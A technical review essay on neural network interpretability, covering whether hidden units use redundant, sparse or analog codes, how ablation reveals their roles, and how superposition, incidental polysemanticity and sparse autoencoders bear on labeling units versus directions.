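In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what a unit contributes to the output as well as what activates it. For example, one unit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the token "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The unit responds to two unrelated subjects but has one role when judged by its output. By this output measure, a unit contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the sampled cases.

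These percentages describe how many roles each unit has, so they don't measure redundancy, which is the number of units that share a role. Two hundred units with clear roles would each count as having one main role, whether those roles were identical or distinct. High scores are therefore compatible with either redundant or sparse coding.

Shone and Dunlap also found that they usually had to change many units before a model got a fact wrong, so losing any one unit rarely matters, as in a redundant layer. But the units involved generally represented different concepts related to the fact, which suggests a division of labor more than duplication.

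### How many units a token needs

Tigges and colleagues also call units sparse, but in the neuroscientists' sense that few matter for each input. When they kept only the most strongly activated 7.8 percent of the units in the selected experts for each token and set the rest to zero, the model's loss rose by just 2.9 percent. The retained units can change from token to token, so a unit that is unnecessary for one token may be essential for another. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) likewise find that a model's computations can be described as sparsely with its units as with the features of sparse autoencoders, which are additional networks trained to break activations into simpler parts.

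If coding were sparse in van Meegen and Sompolinsky's sense, the number of units that do the work should not grow with the layer. On the forum LessWrong, inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many units 23 open models need per token if their loss may rise by 2.9 percent. In the four families of dense models, which use all their units on every token, the results were:

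| Model family | Growth in model size | Units needed per token | Growth in units needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 100-fold | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 23-fold | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 7-fold | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 4-fold | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

The share of units needed fell with model size in every family, from 37.9 to 21.5 percent in Gemma 3, while their number kept rising. The rising number suggests that the task doesn't depend on only a fixed handful of outliers. The additional units aren't necessarily copies, though, because larger models have more layers, and their better predictions may require units with new roles.

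Part of the apparent selectivity in mixture-of-experts models may come from how they sort tokens. In two such models, inneratom-ai grouped tokens with an ordinary clustering algorithm instead of the model's own routing, and the units looked almost as selective within these groups as within the model's own. inneratom-ai has not yet repeated this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, or tested Cammarata's figure of 90 percent.

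### More classes than units, and no sigmoidal twin

It isn't clear what a code should refer to in a language model. Predicting the next token is formally classification, but a model such as Qwen3-32B has more than 100,000 classes. No layer of that model has that many hidden units, so one outlier per class is impossible. Researchers can group texts by topic or grammar instead, but then the codes depend on the categories they choose.

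Training differs too. Language models usually learn with variants of Adam and train on much of their data only once or a few times, so they don't spend long at zero training error while a prior slowly reshapes their weights. In a SwiGLU unit, doubling both weighted sums quadruples the activation when the gate is strongly positive, so the unit's incoming and readout weights balance differently from those of a ReLU unit.

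None of these studies compared its model with an otherwise identical one that has sigmoidal units, so we can't tell from their results whether the activation function is responsible for what they found. Such a comparison should be feasible for wide image classifiers. One could train Doimo and colleagues' networks with ordinary ReLU and with a ReLU capped at 1, keep everything else the same, and count how many units share each pattern of class averages as the layers widen.

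## What the groupings mean for interpreting single units

To explain what a trained network does, a researcher must choose between describing single units and describing patterns of activation spread over many units. Van Meegen and Sompolinsky see their coding schemes as support for describing single units. Reordering the units leaves a scheme intact, whereas mixing them hides it, and they argue that this extra structure makes the representation highly interpretable. Their argument requires that units keep their roles, which symmetry breaking provides, and that these roles correspond to units rather than to mixtures of units, which it does not provide.

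### Why a label can stick

Suppose unit 17 responds to the first class after training. In a linear network, further noisy training would eventually change that response. In the last layer of a sigmoidal or ReLU network, the unit's role is frozen, so it would continue to respond to the first class.

In the last layer, a label also describes the unit's effect, because the signs of the readout weights match the code. Elsewhere, labels often don't. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, warn that a network does not necessarily use everything an observer can read from its activations. They cite a proof that suitable random, untrained layers make the "and" of every pair in a set of yes-or-no features readable.

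Broken permutation symmetry ensures that units keep different roles, but a unit's role can still be a mix of unrelated things, even if that role never changes.

### Rotating two units by 45 degrees

The second part of the argument concerns mixtures. Take two units, one active only on class 1 and the other only on class 2, and rotate their activations by 45 degrees:

| Input | Unit A | Unit B | Rotated A | Rotated B |
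|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Class 2 | 0 | 1 | −0.71 | 0.71 |

The rotation doesn't change the kernel, since two inputs still have an overlap of 1 if they belong to the same class and 0 if they don't. The outputs don't change either if the readout weights rotate along with the activations. But the units can no longer be labeled by class. Rotated A responds to both classes with opposite signs, and rotated B responds identically to both, so anyone who examined B alone would conclude that it ignores the class.

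A sigmoidal or ReLU layer can't produce this rotated pattern, because its activations are never negative. The more general obstacle is that the activation function acts on each unit separately. If the two preactivations are 2 and −1, applying ReLU and then rotating gives 1.41 and 1.41, but rotating before applying ReLU gives 2.12 and 0.71. Changing the incoming weights therefore can't reproduce the rotation, and the unit axes are different from all other axes.

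For linear units, rotating before or after the activation function gives the same result, so the weights can absorb any rotation. Rotation also preserves the sum of squared weights, which leaves the Gaussian prior unchanged. Every rotated version of a linear network is therefore exactly as probable as the original, and the network can move between versions in tiny steps without passing through less probable weights. This is why units in an analog code have no fixed roles to label.

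Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, call the axes that the architecture singles out in this way a "privileged basis". They add that a network with a privileged basis may still represent features as combinations of units. An activation function applied unit by unit therefore makes single-unit labels possible but does not guarantee them. For the tasks it analyzes, the mean-field theory also predicts which codes the units will have.

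### A readable unit can answer to several classes

A unit with code 1-1-0 is easy to interpret, but it isn't monosemantic if each class is a separate concept. Under the monosemanticity score from *Revenge of Monosemanticity*, a fully saturated unit with code 1-0-0 would score 1, while a 1-1-0 unit would score 1/2, just short of the threshold for counting as monosemantic.

With three classes, the code 1-1-0 can be interpreted as a single concept, "not the third class". Single-concept interpretations become less convincing as classes are added. With ten classes, there are 1,022 codes that are neither all ones nor all zeros, and a unit active on the second, fifth and ninth classes has a short, exact description that may not correspond to any concept.

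Even with three classes, whether single-class units exist can depend on a numerical convention, the target value for the incorrect classes. The sampled sigmoidal networks had such units when this target was 0.1 but not when it was 0.4. Someone searching for monosemantic units would therefore find them only with the 0.1 target, although the networks had memorized the same labels in both cases.

A label also applies to only one network. Another training run may give unit 17 a different role, because the numbering of hidden units is arbitrary. *Task-dependent clustering in permutation-aligned neural network weights* deals with this problem when comparing 30 small classifiers, each with 64 ReLU units. The coding scheme should still carry over from run to run, and in sigmoidal networks, so should the share of units with each code.

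In the first layer of van Meegen and Sompolinsky's deeper sigmoidal networks, labels don't last even within one run, because units exchange codes during sampling. A first-layer label remains true of a saved copy of the network, whose weights are fixed, but it could be false of a copy saved later in the same run. Labels can also fail on new inputs, as they did for the grayscale CIFAR10 photographs.

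### What deleting a unit reveals

A common way to test a unit's label is to set its activation to zero (ablation) and observe the output. The coding scheme largely determines the result. The following figures are calculated from the mean-field solutions for 500 units, not measured. The threshold network has readout weights of +2 and −2, with 250 units active on each class.

| Network | Units deleted | Output for the affected class |
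|---|---|---|
| Threshold | One of the 250 units active on the class | 1 → 0.996 |
| Threshold | Half of those units | 1 → 0.5 |
| Threshold | All 250 | 1 → 0 |
| ReLU | One of the 497 bulk units | 1 → 0.9999 |
| ReLU | The outlier for the largest class | 1 → 0.06 |
| ReLU | The outlier for a smaller class | 1 → −0.02 |

Deleting one redundant unit changes the output by 2/500, or 0.004, which few experiments would detect. Deleting a bulk unit in the ReLU network changes it even less. Both would count as null results, even though the redundant unit belongs to a group the network needs and the bulk unit is nearly irrelevant. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to sort the units by code and delete whole groups.

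Deleting the ReLU outlier for a class leaves only the bulk to respond to that class, and the bulk slightly favors the largest class. The network therefore assigns every input from a smaller class to the largest class once the smaller class's outlier is gone. Inputs from the largest class are still classified correctly after its outlier is deleted, even though the output loses 94 percent of its size, because the largest class scores 0.06 and the other two score −0.03. Counting only errors on the training set would miss this damage.

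In *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018), Morcos and colleagues deleted units from image classifiers and found that a unit's class selectivity poorly predicted how much the network depended on it. Redundant coding would produce this result even if the network relied only on selective units, because each would have hundreds of substitutes. In a layer with sparse coding, selectivity should predict importance well, since the outliers are both the most selective units and the ones that matter.

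Morcos and colleagues also deleted growing numbers of units at random. Networks that memorized random labels deteriorated sooner than networks trained on true labels, which suggests that memorization makes a network rely on fewer units. The coding schemes suggest that this link isn't universal. Deleting a random half of the threshold layer would roughly halve the outputs and leave every classification unchanged, even though such a layer can memorize random labels. The ReLU network trained on digits does generalize, but deleting a random half of its units would have about a 7/8 chance of removing at least one of the three outliers.

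Bolei Zhou and colleagues later confirmed, in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018), that a unit's selectivity is a poor predictor of its effect on overall accuracy. But deleting single units considerably reduced accuracy on particular classes, and selectivity helped to predict which units mattered for which class. Such damage is easy to miss in overall accuracy. In a classifier with 1,000 equally common classes, getting every example of one class wrong lowers overall accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points.

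In *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020), Leavitt and Morcos penalized selectivity during training instead of deleting selective units. They could reduce it substantially in a CIFAR10 classifier without loss of accuracy, so the network didn't need selective units to do well. Selective units could still contribute to performance in networks that have them, because a task can have several good solutions and the penalty pushes training toward a different one.

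### More features than units

The usual explanation for polysemantic units is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is a property that a minority of inputs have, such as being written in French.

Shi and colleagues give the smallest example. A network must store two features, each either present (1) or absent (0), in one number h, so it stores the first minus the second. A ReLU applied to h recovers the first feature, and a ReLU applied to −h recovers the second. This fails only when both features are present, because they cancel. If each is present in 5 percent of inputs, independently of the other, both are present in one of every 400 inputs on average, and the ReLU readings explain about 95 percent of each feature's variance. A linear reading explains at most 50 percent, however rare the features are.

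In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to see when such sharing occurs. Units went from monosemantic to polysemantic as the features became rarer, and both kinds could exist in the same model. In one case with ten features and five units, each feature corresponded to a pair of units when it was present in at most 4 percent of inputs. Five units form exactly ten pairs, so each unit served four features.

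Representing features is easier than computing with them. In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) trained a network with 50 ReLU units to compute the ReLU of each of 100 inputs, only two of which were nonzero on average. Under squared error, the network learned half of the functions and did not learn the rest. When they trained it on the fourth power of the error instead, which penalizes large errors more heavily, it learned all 100 about equally well, though its outputs were somewhat too small.

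In the second network, each feature activated its own set of five to seven units, and each unit belonged to the sets of 10 to 12 features. To check that these sets act as identifiers, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved one feature's activations onto the units of another feature with a set of the same size. The strongest output was always the second feature. Replacing the learned sets with well-designed artificial ones raised the loss by only about 12 percent, so which units serve which feature is largely arbitrary.

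In the sparse groups of ReLU units, units have distinct roles, but none has a simple label. Deleting one unit should weaken 10 to 12 outputs by very roughly a fifth each, because four to six other units also contribute to each feature. The damage would be more visible than in a redundant layer but would not point to a single feature.

Van Meegen and Sompolinsky use a squared-error loss, which may discourage sharing in their networks too. However, Shi and colleagues caution against a general rule, since toy models that only have to store features do share units under squared error.

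### Sharing by accident

Lecomte and colleagues (2023) proposed that units can become polysemantic even when there are enough for every feature. In their models, random initial weights can steer several features toward the same unit, and regularization or noise can then keep them there. They called this incidental polysemanticity. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) describes their mathematical result that a constant fraction of features can come to share a unit in this way even when units outnumber features.

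Features can share a unit by chance, much as people in a group can share a birthday. If each of 500 features were assigned at random to one of 1,000 units, about 39 percent of the features would share a unit with at least one other, even though 500 units would be enough to give each feature its own. Making the layer ten times as wide would reduce the figure to about 5 percent, so extra width makes chance sharing rarer but doesn't rule it out.

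The two accounts predict different patterns of sharing. If scarcity is the cause, sharing should largely disappear once there are more units than features worth representing, and features that share a unit should tend to be ones that rarely occur together, since those interfere least. If accident is the cause, the pairings should look random and change with the initial weights. Shi and colleagues mention an experiment by Kong and colleagues (2026) that fits the scarcity account. Splitting units into a larger number of units with fewer connections each, while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed, reduced measures of polysemanticity and raised accuracy on logical tasks, most of all where many features had shared each unit. But nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a normally trained model.

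Neither scarcity nor random collision explains the two-class units in the sigmoidal networks. Units aren't scarce, because there are 500 for three classes. If each class were assigned at random to one of those units, the chance that any two classes would share one would be 0.6 percent, yet at some targets every unit responds to at least two classes. The units respond to several classes because the posterior favors that arrangement, so mixed responses can arise even when units are plentiful and chance plays little part.

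### Why three classes can't test superposition

For the same reason, a three-class task does not test superposition. With 167 units per class, a network has enough room to avoid both dropping features and letting them interfere. The theory also assumes ample room, since it fixes the number of classes while the layer grows without limit. In addition, superposition causes interference when two features that share units occur in the same input, and no input in this task belongs to two classes.

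Shi and colleagues say that features are in superposition if their directions overlap and one decoder can recover them all, which doesn't by itself require more features than units. A saturated sigmoidal layer divided equally among the codes 1-1-0, 1-0-1 and 0-1-1 meets this definition, since any two classes share a third of the layer and their activation patterns are 60 degrees apart. But the layer holds only 0.006 features per unit, and the interesting claim about superposition is that this ratio can exceed 1.

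A real test would need many features and few units. One could sample networks with, say, 50 hidden units on a task with several hundred labels, where any small combination of labels can apply to the same input. These networks could not use sparse coding with a separate outlier unit for each label, so one could see whether the units share labels, ignore some of them, or do both.

### Units or learned directions

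If units are polysemantic, researchers can instead look for directions, which are weighted combinations of units that respond to one concept. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) argue for this approach in three steps in *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes*. Theory suggests that a network trained to classify recovers the underlying features of its data up to a linear mixing. If only a few features are present at a time, methods from compressed sensing can undo the mixing. Tests with people then check whether the recovered features match human concepts.

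Their earlier preprint, *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025), illustrates the linear part with an image model. Adding the model's activations for a picture of an elephant to its activations for a picture of a pink ball gives approximately its activations for a picture of both. The preprint also cites their 2023 finding that combinations of units in convolutional networks were on average more interpretable than single units.

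Some of the other evidence that Klindt and colleagues collect is less informative about units. In one study of word vectors, which represent each word by a list of numbers, people had to pick out the word that didn't belong in a group. They succeeded 57 percent of the time when the groups came from the original axes and 71 percent when they came from sparse combinations. But no activation function acts on those axes individually, so there was little reason to expect them to be meaningful, and the result doesn't carry over to ReLU units.

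The three-class task gives a clearer argument for directions. In the layer with codes 1-1-0, 1-0-1 and 0-1-1, no unit is monosemantic. But adding the average activations of the first two groups and subtracting that of the third gives 2 on the first class and 0 on the others. This direction is monosemantic, and the readout weights for the first class have the same pattern of signs. So even without superposition, directions can describe what the output layer reads better than units do, although units still better describe how the hidden layer stores that information.

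The right directions are hard to find when nobody knows the features in advance. The standard tool is the sparse autoencoder. Shi and colleagues cite work by Korznikov and colleagues (2026) in which sparse autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several common tests. Sparse autoencoders can also split one feature into several, and according to analyses of simplified cases, they recover the true features only under strict conditions. Some concepts may not correspond to a single direction, since certain quantities in language models vary along curves.

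Labeling units presents a similar problem. Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) found coherent patterns in the most strongly activating examples about as often for random directions as for trained units. A convincing set of top examples is therefore weak evidence for either approach. The 2026 reports of mostly single-role units in language models rely partly on stricter tests, such as measuring what a unit contributes to the output, but there is still no list of true features to check the results against.

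Small networks whose workings are known can provide such a list. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim plan to use theirs to test interpretability methods. A sampled sigmoidal layer would be a useful second test, because a correct description of it consists of a few large groups of units with the same code and one direction per class that spans the groups. A method that reported hundreds of separate features would be treating noise among redundant units as structure.
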